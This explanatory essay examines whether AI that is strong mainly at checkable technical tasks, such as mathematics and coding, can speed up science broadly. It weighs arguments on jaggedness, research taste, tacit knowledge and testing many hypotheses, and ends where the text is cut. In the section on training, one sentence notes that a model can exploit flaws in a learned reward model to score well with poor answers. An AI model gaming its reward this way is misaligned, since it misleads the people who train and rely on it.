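# Whether AI that excels mainly at technical problems can produce broad scientific progress

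## Uneven AI ability and what scientific progress consists of

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has uneven ability, which researchers often call jaggedness, when it is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others that people find easier. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are uneven in this way. They are strongest in mathematics and programming, and in 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades. The models are less reliable at everyday reasoning and at open-ended work, where there is no known correct answer to check against. Most sciences need both kinds of ability, and researchers disagree about whether AI that excels mainly at technical problems can speed up science as a whole.

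*How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, April 2026) compares two results. Systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they recommended walking.

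Some models had already stopped making this mistake when the article appeared. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* posed the same question early in 2026. On a single try, 42 of the 53 models wrongly chose walking, but five, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right ten times out of ten. Only 71.5% of 10,000 people were right, so the question is a weaker test of the gap between people and machines than its fame suggests. Good models still failed harder questions of the same type in July, when Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* The best model avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, but the researchers had selected the questions because they made a model fail. Neither test included Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, which belong to the leading model families of late 2026. On SimpleBench, a broader set of everyday trick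 questions, Tabbit listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% in September, slightly above a human baseline of 83.7% based on nine people.

### Technical tasks and judgement

A technical task has a stated problem and an agreed test of success. Solving an Olympiad problem is one example, and making a program pass its tests is another. A checkable task is one whose answer someone can grade quickly, cheaply and reliably, often with a computer. Much of the technical work at which AI excels is also checkable, but some technical tasks are not. Finding out whether a drug lengthens the lives of people with a certain cancer is a technical task, because doctors agree that a clinical trial is the way to settle the question, but the trial may take years, so the answer can't be checked quickly.

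Judgement is deciding well where no agreed test exists, for example about which question matters, what a result means, or when a standard method does not fit the case. Research taste is judgement in picking problems, ideas and experiments that turn out to be worth the effort. Scientists get feedback on their taste late, and one who abandons a line of work may never learn whether it would have succeeded.

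Common sense is everyday knowledge of how the world and people work, used without being told to use it. Models that get the car question wrong often have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it. After models failed, Wu and colleagues asked them about the relevant fact separately from the original task, and the models often answered correctly.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that practitioners have not written down, such as the feel of a healthy cell culture or of a car entering a bend. *DrivingBench* (2026) tested general AI models on driving a Toyota Corolla around a course of traffic cones, and 8 of the 11 attempts failed at the first turn. Missing know-how is one possible reason, as are slow responses and poor vision.

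### Jaggedness as a measurable profile

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the observation that AI ability is uneven to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning took machines relatively little computation compared with perception. The paper credits the word "jaggedness" to a 2023 study of office work by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which a task's difficulty for people was a poor guide to whether AI could do it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024. In a post that Metz quotes, he wrote that some things work extremely well, others fail catastrophically, and "it's not always obvious which is which". He thought that many human abilities, by contrast, are correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

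Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to put a number on this. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

The score z is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails people on a task. It is capped at a limit such as 3 in either direction so that one superhuman result cannot outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped scores across all tasks. J is 0 if a system beats people by the same margin on every task, or trails them by the same margin on every task.

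Their worked example uses two tests. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24 (σ = 3.5), so z is 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% (σ = 22.8 points), so z is −1.02, and J is 1.50. For its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, the z values are 2.29 and 0.47, and J falls to 0.91. Two tests are far too few to show that models in general are becoming less uneven, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method. Because z is capped at three standard deviations above the human average, any gain beyond that point, even the proof of an open conjecture, leaves a model's value on that task unchanged.

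AI systems can improve quickly at tasks they once did badly. In April 2026 Metz reported that the leading systems had failed to master any of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only notes that it chose to keep. In a set-up that also preserved its reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9%. Any list of current weaknesses therefore goes out of date quickly, but the process that makes AI ability uneven has changed much less.

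### How training produces the uneven profile

Training begins with text. As The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains, developers feed the model a passage with its last word missing, and the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical settings that determine its output, to make the missing word more probable. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had about 175 billion parameters. Repeating this process over a vast number of web pages, books and transcripts gives the model fluent language and very wide knowledge. But Metz points out that the internet holds comparatively little information about the physical world, and tacit knowledge is by definition unwritten.

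Developers next train the model to be useful in conversation. People compare several responses and pick the best, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores new answers in their place. This works for tasks that no program can grade. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook on this kind of training, the weakness is that a learned score only approximates what people want. A model under training can exploit errors in the approximation to get high scores for poor answers.

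Reinforcement learning on checkable answers avoids that weakness. The model attempts a problem, a program grades the attempt, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Karpathy, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), described this as the major new stage that developers added in 2025. Models trained this way learned to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between strategies, without anyone programming them to.

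Karpathy's *Verifiability* lists three conditions a task must meet for the method to work: the model must be able to start afresh, it must be able to make a great many attempts, and an automatic process must reward each attempt. Proving theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step, meets all three. A model can try the same theorem thousands of times, and the checker accepts or rejects each proof. Choosing a research programme meets none of the conditions. A laboratory cannot rerun the same five years, it gets few attempts, and its members may still disagree at the end about whether the choice was a good one.

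Cost also favors tasks that a program can grade. A grading program returns the same score every time, almost instantly and for almost no money, so *What Broke & Why* advises trainers to make tasks checkable whenever they can, and its own examples lean towards such tasks for the same reason. Ability therefore grows fastest where grading is cheap, which may not be where people find the work easy. The economist Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto told Metz that coding, the source of much of the enthusiasm about AI, is not representative of what AI does, because feedback on code is so easy to obtain.

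It is less clear how deep the unevenness goes. Experiments in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) suggest that part of it reflects what trainers choose to reward. When the researchers mixed chat prompts into mathematical training and used one reward model to score both, the trained model kept its gains in mathematics and added most of the available gains on open-ended tests. But those tests grade chat replies, which is a different task from grading a research agenda. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, is more pessimistic. The Yale Review quotes him as saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", a problem he considers fundamental.

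### Two senses of "narrow"

People call AI "narrow" in two senses, and they often switch between them when arguing about science. A specialised system is narrow because its makers built it for one problem. The best-known scientific example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes such systems from assistants that help researchers on request, agents that carry out longer projects, and hybrid systems that also run laboratory robots. Assistants typically run on general language models. These models will attempt almost any task, and are narrow only in that they are much better at technical work than at other work.

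AlphaFold's builders decided which problem was worth working on, and nobody asks the system which disease deserves study. A general model will answer that question fluently whether or not the answer is any good, and, as Weeraman told Metz, it is hard to tell when these systems will fail at something a person can do. The dispute about one-sided ability is mostly about general models because researchers are starting to give them whole projects.

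### The stages of research

A research project passes through roughly seven stages:

1. choosing a question
2. framing it in a form that someone can answer
3. forming a hypothesis
4. designing a test
5. carrying it out
6. interpreting the result
7. getting the result accepted and used

Real projects jump back and forth, but the discovery that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers included all seven. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples of stomach lining and decided that they needed explaining, although most doctors thought stomach acid kept bacteria out. He and Barry Marshall, a younger doctor, asked which patients carried the bacteria and came to suspect that they caused inflammation and ulcers. Growing them in the laboratory took many failed attempts, and in 1984 Marshall drank a culture. He developed inflammation but no ulcer, so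 even that result left room for interpretation. Most doctors kept prescribing drugs against acid, and an expert panel in the United States did not recommend antibiotics until 1994.

Growing the bacterium and counting infected patients were technical tasks, but deciding that the bacterium deserved attention was a matter of taste, and in 1979 no test could have shown whether that decision was right.

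AI now takes part in most of these stages. Systems called "AI scientists" use one or more models to propose hypotheses, plan or run tests, and write up the results with little human help. Jedlička describes agents that survey the literature, generate hypotheses, design experiments and criticise one another's proposals, while the human scientist's role can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. In this arrangement, people still largely choose the question, and the wider profession decides whether to accept the results. The description does not show how well the agents perform the stages in between.

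Scientific progress is broad when accepted, usable results arrive faster across most fields, including those such as medicine and ecology, where the evidence comes from patients or from several seasons of observation. Stanford's AI Index, which Jedlička cites, counted about 80,000 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, over a quarter more than the year before. This is good evidence that researchers have adopted AI tools, but poor evidence that their fields are progressing faster. AI does not need to be broadly able to produce broad progress, because an advance in a few technical fields could spread to others, much as cheaper computing did.

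### The sceptical argument

The case against one-sided AI as an engine of science comes down to three premises:

1. These systems lack judgement.
2. Broad scientific progress needs judgement.
3. Nothing else can stand in for the judgement that they lack.

If all three premises are true, AI that excels mainly at technical problems cannot produce broad scientific progress. But the premises have stronger and weaker versions. Lacking judgement may mean having none, or having less than a good scientist. And since people do have judgement, the claim that nothing can make up for the AI's lack of it must mean that scientists cannot supply enough judgement, fast enough, for machines that produce thousands of proofs and hypotheses. The conclusion is then weaker too, because science would still advance broadly, at whatever speed human judgement allowed.

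People who think that technical ability is enough can grant that today's models lack judgement. Some argue that progress doesn't need much of it. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that where answers are easy to check, a single correct proof or one material with the right properties solves the problem, however many foolish attempts came before. Others argue that people can make up for the lack of judgement by taking the tasks at which AI is weak and leaving it the rest. Coey also doubts that the lack will last. AI has caught up with people at recognising faces and producing language, skills that evolution presumably favoured in our ancestors, and he sees no strong reason why scientific taste should be different.

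Some people accept all three premises but think science needs judgement that these systems lack. They expect training on checkable answers to keep improving technical ability without improving judgement, and they doubt that human supervisors or large numbers of attempts can make up for this.

People who think experiments and institutions limit how fast science moves agree that science needs judgement, but their argument does not depend on whether AI has it. They can reject the third premise, accept that scientists will supply whatever judgement AI lacks, and still expect slow progress. They think the slowest steps are growing cells, following patients and persuading the profession. An AI with excellent judgement might have pointed Warren to the right hypothesis in 1979, but he would still have had to culture the bacterium and convince doctors.

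## The case that technical ability is enough

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that AI can transform science even if its taste never becomes better than a person's. *Superintelligence is already here, today*, a 2026 essay in his newsletter Noahpinion, notes that computers had superhuman memory and speed long before chatbots, but could not read a paper or follow an argument. Language models added those abilities at roughly the level of a fairly smart person, and the combination can do things no scientist can, such as reading a field's entire literature in minutes. Smith thinks it possible that taste and intuition have a ceiling not far above what thoughtful people already manage. AI may turn out to be like Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, who seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but who, Smith expects, would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person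 when discussing where to have lunch.

Smith's argument therefore requires only ordinary judgement, not genius, in choosing questions. That judgement can come from the model or from the scientists who use it, as long as the model is also very fast, remembers a great deal and has read widely. There are four separate arguments that this is enough: AI adds researchers, it can read across every field, it can test thousands of guesses, and scientists can restate many of their problems so that a machine can grade the answers.

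### Numbers and speed

Research productivity has fallen in most countries over the last half century while the number of researchers has grown rapidly, writes Jack Clark in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described this trend in an October 2026 lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok.

Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, discusses two constraints that may explain this. One is a shortage of talent. The most able people tend to go into the hardest research fields first, so a country that hires ten times as many researchers gets worse ones on average. Smith cites a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, who estimated that this effect had lowered average researcher ability in the United States by 37% to 53%. The other is the "burden of knowledge", which means that the more researchers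 have discovered in a field, the longer a newcomer takes to reach its frontier.

AI would remove both constraints. Once a model can do a researcher's work, anyone with enough chips and electricity can run more copies, and every copy starts with the same knowledge. Clark used himself as a contrast, since there is only one of him and he needed almost 40 years to gain the experience to give the speech. He imagined the world's roughly ten million human researchers leading a billion digital ones, or about a hundred each, according to ifeng's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), a somewhat sensational Chinese report of the lecture.

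In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2024), predicted that millions of copies of a model, each working faster than a person, would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He called them "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He conceded that cells and animals grow at their own speed, some data do not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits slow people down. But he expected intelligence to find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with better laboratory tests.

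Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, and part of his description has come true, since AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. But the system he described was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could carry out long projects on its own. The 5 to 10 years in his forecast would begin only once that system exists. Because its abilities would be much more even than those of today's models, the forecast gives little direct support to the claim that one-sided ability is enough. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) sets the forecast beside similar ones from other laboratory heads and takes a "cautiously ambivalent" view.

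The trouble with counting copies as researchers is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a laboratory asks n copies of a model to rate a research proposal and averages their ratings. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent raters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If, for illustration, ρ = 0.1, then 1,000 copies are equivalent to about ten independent raters. A million copies would also be equivalent to about ten, because the expression approaches 1/ρ as n grows. Adding copies therefore helps much less with judgement than with checkable tasks, where one correct attempt is enough.

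Smith has a good reply: the copies need not agree or even cooperate. He leaves open whether huge teams of agents can solve a single problem much faster, but says they can work on many questions in parallel. His earlier essay quotes Tao on how this changes mathematics. People work for months on a few hard problems, whereas AI can try 20 techniques on each of 1,000 problems and keep whatever succeeds. No mathematician would go through 1,000 problems to find the 12 easiest. Smith thinks these small results add up, and that an obscure one occasionally turns out to matter a great deal.

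A sweep like this needs a list of problems, though. Tao was talking about the around 1,179 conjectures made by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who used his own taste in choosing each one. Most sciences have no comparable list with an agreed test for each entry.

Estimates of AI's effect on the economy vary widely, even within Anthropic. ifeng reports three scenarios from the company's economists for American output in 2030, against a baseline of $33.5 trillion. AI adds 1.6% in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the substantial one and 32.4% in the extreme one, and only the last resembles the future in Clark's lecture. IMF head Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, says AI could raise global growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade. That would add about 2% over four years, close to Anthropic's modest scenario. Clark was more cautious in 2025, when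 he predicted growth of 3 to 5%, partly because the physical world resists digital change, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*.

### Reading across all fields

More researchers would help less if each knew only one narrow subject. A human scientist can become expert in one or two complex fields, while a language model is trained on text from all of them. Smith adds that AI can switch to a new line of research more easily than people.

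Marian Kechlibar, a reader of his earlier essay, gave an example from number theory. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles did most of the work of proving it in the 1990s, but he relied on a link that Gerhard Frey had noticed. Frey saw that a counterexample would produce an elliptic curve, an object from another part of mathematics, that lacked a property called modularity. Mathematicians could then try to prove the theorem by showing that all the relevant curves are modular. Kechlibar argues that such links are rare because mathematics is now so large that specialists barely know what happens in neighbouring subfields, and that AI does not have that limitation.

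Much of the benefit may come from the more mundane work of finding what is already known. Another reader, a theoretical physicist, asks a model whether a concept exists in other disciplines, and it lists the fields that use the same idea under different names. Scientists who find an existing method this way don't have to reinvent it. In early results on Erdős's conjectures, AI tools helped move about 100 of them into the "solved" column in the months after October 2025, mostly by serving as a powerful literature search.

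AI now contributes to mathematics, designs viruses and drug candidates, and operates laboratory equipment, and most of these uses rely on the same underlying model. Clark concludes that improving that model can help many sciences at once. Narrow strength could then lead to broad progress, although Clark calls his examples "first signs", and they aren't evidence of how fast whole fields are moving.

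The scientific literature leaves out tacit knowledge and most failed experiments, and some of its results are wrong. A model trained on all of it can propose many links between fields, including one that a laboratory tried years ago and abandoned without publishing. It also isn't obvious which links deserve attention. Frey's link was valuable partly because mathematicians recognised that it opened a way to a famous problem.

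Defenders of the argument can accept this and still say that a link is useful as a guess. Mathematicians can check the guess with a proof, but laboratory scientists have to run an experiment, so the value of wide reading in their fields depends on how many of the suggested links they can test.

### Testing many guesses in place of choosing well

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, devised a thought experiment about this question before the current generation of AI existed. *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (Alexander, 2019) defends people with many strange ideas and argues that we should judge such thinkers by their best ones. Isaac Newton, for example, looked for codes in the Bible and practised alchemy, but he also developed a theory of gravity.

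Alexander asked readers to imagine a black box that produces a scientific hypothesis each time someone presses its button. Half of the hypotheses are false, and the other half are true and as important as relativity. He thought the box would quickly become the most valuable object in the world, because people would only have to test its hypotheses. He compared Albert Einstein, who came up with relativity, with Arthur Eddington, who tested it during a solar eclipse in 1919. He argued that somebody else could have done Eddington's work, so ideas are scarcer than tests, and testing two hypotheses to find one as good as Einstein's would be well worth the effort. He guessed that the box would still be the most valuable object if only 1% of its hypotheses were right, and even 0.1% seemed pretty good to him.

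Whether he is right depends on what a test costs. Suppose a share q of the guesses is right and each test costs c. If the guesses succeed independently of one another, it takes 1/q tests on average to find one that is right, so the average cost of a discovery is:

c / q

The numbers below are invented.

| Share of guesses that are right | Cost per discovery if a test costs $10 | Cost per discovery if a test costs $10 million |
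|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $10 billion |
| 10% | $100 | $100 million |
| 50% | $20 | $20 million |

Good judgement raises q, the share of tested guesses that are right, because a scientist with good taste discards most of the bad guesses before anyone tests them. If each test costs $10, raising q from 0.1% to 10% saves $9,900 per discovery, and a laboratory may prefer to skip the thinking and run the tests. If each test costs $10 million, the same improvement saves $9.9 billion. Testing can therefore replace judgement only when tests are cheap. Even when q is 10%, a discovery that needs the expensive tests costs $100 million, 10,000 times as much as one made with $10 tests and a q of 0.1%.

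Alexander's own example is one where testing is hard. Total solar eclipses happen about once every 18 months, so testing a thousand hypotheses that each needed a separate eclipse would take about 1,500 years. He also suggested asking the box for cancer cures and testing them all on rats and volunteers. A true cure might well be worth $10 billion, but it would be hard to find enough volunteers for a thousand drugs of which 999 don't work.

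The calculation also assumes that tests are never wrong. Suppose that a laboratory checks 100,000 guesses, of which 0.1%, or 100, are right, and that its test passes all the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones. Of the 1,099 guesses that pass, 999 are wrong, or about nine out of ten. Testing those 1,099 again leaves the 100 real discoveries and about 10 false ones. At $10 a test, both rounds together cost about $10,110 per discovery, hardly more than before. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace taste with testing, but retesting works only if the errors are random. If the test measures the wrong thing, a wrong guess that passes once will pass every time.

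Another assumption in the box is that all true hypotheses are important, so a test for truth is also a test for importance. A real model can generate any number of true but useless statements, and the share q has to exclude them. This hardly matters when scientists want one specific thing, such as a material that conducts electricity without loss at room temperature, because any material that passes the test is important. But when they are looking for a better question, they can't tell by testing answers whether they have found one.

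### Turning scientific problems into checkable ones

If easy checking can replace judgement, scientists have a strong reason to make checking easier. They were doing so long before language models. In the 1970s mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to a very large but finite number of cases, and a computer checked them all. Smith cites the proof as an early case of a computer making a breakthrough possible by doing mental work that people could not.

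Biologists have made some of their problems checkable too. Since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have predicted the shapes of proteins before laboratories released the measured shapes. The predictions are then compared with the measurements, and AlphaFold's makers demonstrated its accuracy this way in 2020.

Automated laboratories extend the method to new experiments. Smith describes a project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. The model proposed experiments in protein production, the robots ran them, and the results guided the next round. Production costs fell by 40%. Each round tested about 6,000 combinations. A researcher, who might manage 20 to 30 in a good month, would need roughly 17 to 25 years to test that many.

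However, someone has to decide what to measure. In the Ginkgo project this was easy, because everyone prefers a cheaper protein. Interconnects' *Deep Research, information vs. insight, and the nature of science* describes choosing problems that suit AI as a substantial craft that requires a field with quantitative elements at its centre. Mathematicians had to find a clever reduction before a computer could help with the four-colour theorem. Restating a problem may therefore take as much judgement as solving it.

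The history of stomach ulcer treatment shows how a reasonable measure of success can mislead researchers. Drugs against acid healed most ulcers within weeks, but the ulcers usually came back after patients stopped taking them. If researchers in 1980 had told an AI to maximise the share of ulcers healed after six weeks, it might have designed excellent acid drugs and given nobody a reason to look for bacteria. If they had told it to maximise the number of patients with no ulcer a year after treatment ended, it would have been more likely to arrive at antibiotics. A computer can calculate both measures equally well, but the results don't show which measure is the right one.

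Defenders of technical ability can answer that choosing a measure takes far less judgement than science takes now, because a person chooses it once and the machine can then use it to grade thousands of guesses that scientists would otherwise have had to sift by hand. A good measure also outlasts the project that inspired it, and people eventually notice a bad one, as doctors could see their patients' ulcers returning. Researchers already divide the work this way. In a set of Google projects that Smith's earlier essay describes, people chose the problems, checked every proof and decided what was new, while the model suggested ideas and did the heavy algebra.

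In theoretical physics, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 previously unpublished problems at an average cost of less than $3 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science*. The physicists who set the test changed several of their answers after the models gave different ones. But they cautioned that success on assigned problems had not yet led to new advances by AI agents in their field.

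By making some questions easier to answer, AI may also change which ones scientists ask. Gans, the Toronto economist, has built a mathematical model in which scientists "work to the AI", choosing projects that it can help them complete, so that discoveries settle at the edge of what it can do. In his model this can be good or bad for society, depending on how wide the AI's range is. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* is more pessimistic, and warns that opportunities for individual researchers can add up to harm for science as a whole. A Google DeepMind employee responded on Programmable Mutter that AlphaFold had done the opposite, since it helped researchers work out structures in less-studied areas. He was citing a study that DeepMind had helped to fund, but the mechanism is plausible, because a scientist can more easily take on an obscure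 protein when predicting its structure takes almost no effort.

The amount of judgement left to people varies a great deal between fields. Battery researchers already know they want cells that store more energy, last longer and don't catch fire, so an AI can search for them with little further guidance. An ecologist who wants to know whether a forest is healthy must first decide whether to count its species, weigh its timber or see how it recovers from a drought. The forest that does best on one measure may do badly on another.

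## The case that science needs judgement these systems lack

Researchers who doubt that technical ability is enough for broad scientific progress mostly accept that AI can answer hard questions, but they doubt that it can tell which questions are worth asking or notice when an accepted answer is wrong. Better training data would close some of the gaps they describe, while others may remain as long as AI learns mainly from text.

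### Good students and good researchers

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the AI company Hugging Face, responded to Amodei's forecast that AI would compress decades of research into a few years. Wolf had been a top student in France and won a place at MIT for his doctorate, but then discovered that he was a mediocre researcher. He could predict exam questions, but the only new ideas he could come up with were useless variations on known theories. He thinks AI developers are building systems that are likewise good at exams but poor at original research.

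He argues that developers train and test models on questions whose answers are already known. He thinks major advances come from asking new questions and doubting what the field believes, which getting better at exams doesn't teach. Such advances happen once or twice a year, but in his view they account for most scientific progress, and the rest is "mostly noise". On current trends, he expects "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of Amodei's country of geniuses.

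Wolf's examples support him less well than he suggests. He cites Copernicus for proposing, against the accepted knowledge of his day, that the Earth moves around the Sun. But Aristarchus of Samos had proposed this about 1,800 years earlier, and Copernicus knew of it. Wolf also cites CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier turned into a gene-editing tool. He writes that biologists had regarded CRISPR as an immune system since the 1980s, and that the idea of using it to edit genes took 25 years. But biologists first noticed the DNA sequences in 1987 and confirmed their role in immunity only in 2007, five years before the gene-editing paper. Much of that time went into ordinary laboratory work on what CRISPR does. If ordinary research prepares the way for major advances, an AI that speeds it up should bring more of them, even if it never has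 a revolutionary idea itself.

The AI proofs of 2026 are consistent with his argument. In the essay, he predicted that AI would soon write a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' work, but said this would not count as a paradigm shift. He uses the game of Go as a comparison, saying that mastering it is impressive but inventing it would be harder (Fortune, 2025). In mathematics, he would want a model to connect unrelated fields and open up a new area of research.

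Wolf blames what developers reward, so the limit he describes comes from how models are trained now. But rewarding doubt would not be enough. A model can already list reasons to doubt any accepted belief, even though most of those beliefs are true. Choosing the few doubts that deserve years of work is harder, and scientists often can't explain how they do it.

### Knowledge that scientists cannot put into words

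In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) offered a reason why they can't. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, started from the observation that there are things "that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how. She attends to riding and relies on many small movements without focusing on them, and if she concentrated fully on each movement she could no longer ride. Polanyi called her awareness of riding focal and her awareness of the movements subsidiary. In his account, knowledge is tacit when people attend to a whole by relying on the clues that make it up, which they can't list.

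Polanyi found the same structure in recognising a face, diagnosing a disease and identifying an insect. British police had a file of 550 facial features that a witness could use to assemble a likeness, but the picture was only one clue among others. In psychology experiments, people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. They began to anticipate the shocks, but named the wrong syllables when experimenters questioned them. Polanyi suggested that scientists' hunches may rest largely on clues of this sort.

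Polanyi concluded that rules could never replace tacit knowing, because someone has to judge how to apply each rule, and that judgement is tacit too. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) added that no rules explain how scientists find a good idea to start an inquiry with. In *The Tacit Dimension*, which *more Meno* quotes, he wrote that to see a problem is "to see something that is hidden".

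This raises the puzzle in Plato's dialogue *Meno* of how anyone can search for something without already knowing what it is. Polanyi thought that only tacit knowledge could solve it. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, which appeared online in 2022, argues that the idea of tacit knowledge isn't needed to dispel the puzzle. That seems right, at least for checkable tasks. A mathematician can say exactly what would count as a proof of a conjecture before anyone has found one, but nobody can say that precisely what would count as a good new question.

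Machines might be able to acquire tacit knowledge even if Polanyi is right that people can't write it down as rules, because modern AI can learn from examples instead. Programs now recognise faces, one of his main examples of tacit knowledge, because developers trained neural networks on a great many photographs. The developers can't list the clues the networks use either. But a network needs examples that contain the clues, so whether AI can learn scientists' tacit knowledge depends a great deal on whether anyone has recorded what they see, hear and do.

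Often nobody has written down what makes an experiment work. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe how laboratories tried to build the TEA laser, an early high-voltage gas laser, from circuit diagrams. Many scientists put a heavy capacitor on the bench, the natural place for it, and their lasers did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the top electrode. This kept the connecting wire short, which was essential, but the reason became widely known only later. An AI that had read everything on the subject would probably have put the capacitor on the bench too, unless it had worked out the physics, as the inventor of the mounting probably did.

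### Discovery as the work of a community

Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, thinks scientists acquire such knowledge by belonging to a group. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (September 2026), he compares intelligence to the English language, which exists in a society of speakers and not in any one brain. At the frontier, scientists meet problems nobody foresaw, and their community has to invent language to describe them. A language model learns from what people have already written, so Collins thinks it can imitate a member of the community but cannot help invent that language.

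His historical example is BACON, an early AI program said in the 1980s to have rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON looked for combinations of measurements that stay constant. For Kepler's third law, it needed each planet's average distance from the Sun, D, and the time the planet takes to complete an orbit, P.

| Planet | D (Earth = 1) | P (years) | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
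| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

D and P increase together, so the program divided D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplied the two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplied those to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

Collins objects that the data people gave BACON already fitted the law. Kepler had to work from Tycho Brahe's records of where the planets appeared in the sky and decide which discrepancies were measurement errors. One of his early models of Mars's orbit, based on a circle, missed some of Brahe's positions by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. He trusted Brahe and gave up the circle. The objection is fair for Kepler's first two laws, which describe the shape of an orbit and how a planet's speed changes along it. It is weaker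 for the third, because by then Kepler, like BACON, had a table of distances and periods and was looking for a pattern in it.

Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in what he calls closed spaces, such as chess, mathematics and protein folding, where people have supplied clean data, a model or fixed rules. He calls a science "hypernormal" when its researchers no longer disagree about its basic entities and relationships, and gives molecular biology as an example. In other sciences, much of the work is deciding what to look for and what counts as a result.

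Scientists also have to decide what to ignore. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor argued that the standard type of detector could not work. One called it professionally done, but the group chose not to study it further. Their stated reasons included never having heard of the author or the journal, and the paper's resemblance to other attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne think physicists learn to make these judgements mainly by talking to one another, in conversations that models have no access to. Most of the reasons leave traces in writing, though, and a model could look up the author's record. Collins and Thorne reply that a model relying on such statistics would reject every radical idea, because new ideas start with almost no written support. The physicists knew they might be wrong, and one mentioned "the risk in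 missing an unknown Einstein".

In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tried a new version of the Monty Hall problem on AI models and people. In the original puzzle, a game show contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping for a car, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining box doubles the chance of winning the car. The new version is set after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. All 20 models advised switching without considering the goat's value, but all 10 people whose answers the researchers counted did consider it.

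The contrast is striking, but the researchers left out two of the 14 replies they received. Those two people gave an answer without explaining it, and may have missed the point just as the models did. The researchers also predicted that models would soon solve the puzzle because people would write about it, and they would credit that improvement to people. Only puzzles that nobody has discussed can test this view. The ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions, are close to that, and GPT-6 Astra now does well on them. Collins could answer that a game with fixed rules is a closed space.

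Collins and Thorne concede that a model able to follow speech could learn by sitting among physicists, much as Collins did. They expect it would still lack a physicist's general apprenticeship, which Collins also lacks. The limit therefore comes from what models can access and how their exposure to a community is organised. An outsider can also contribute to a community's discoveries. For example, if a model found a pattern that no existing term described, physicists could name it.

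### How AI scientists are built

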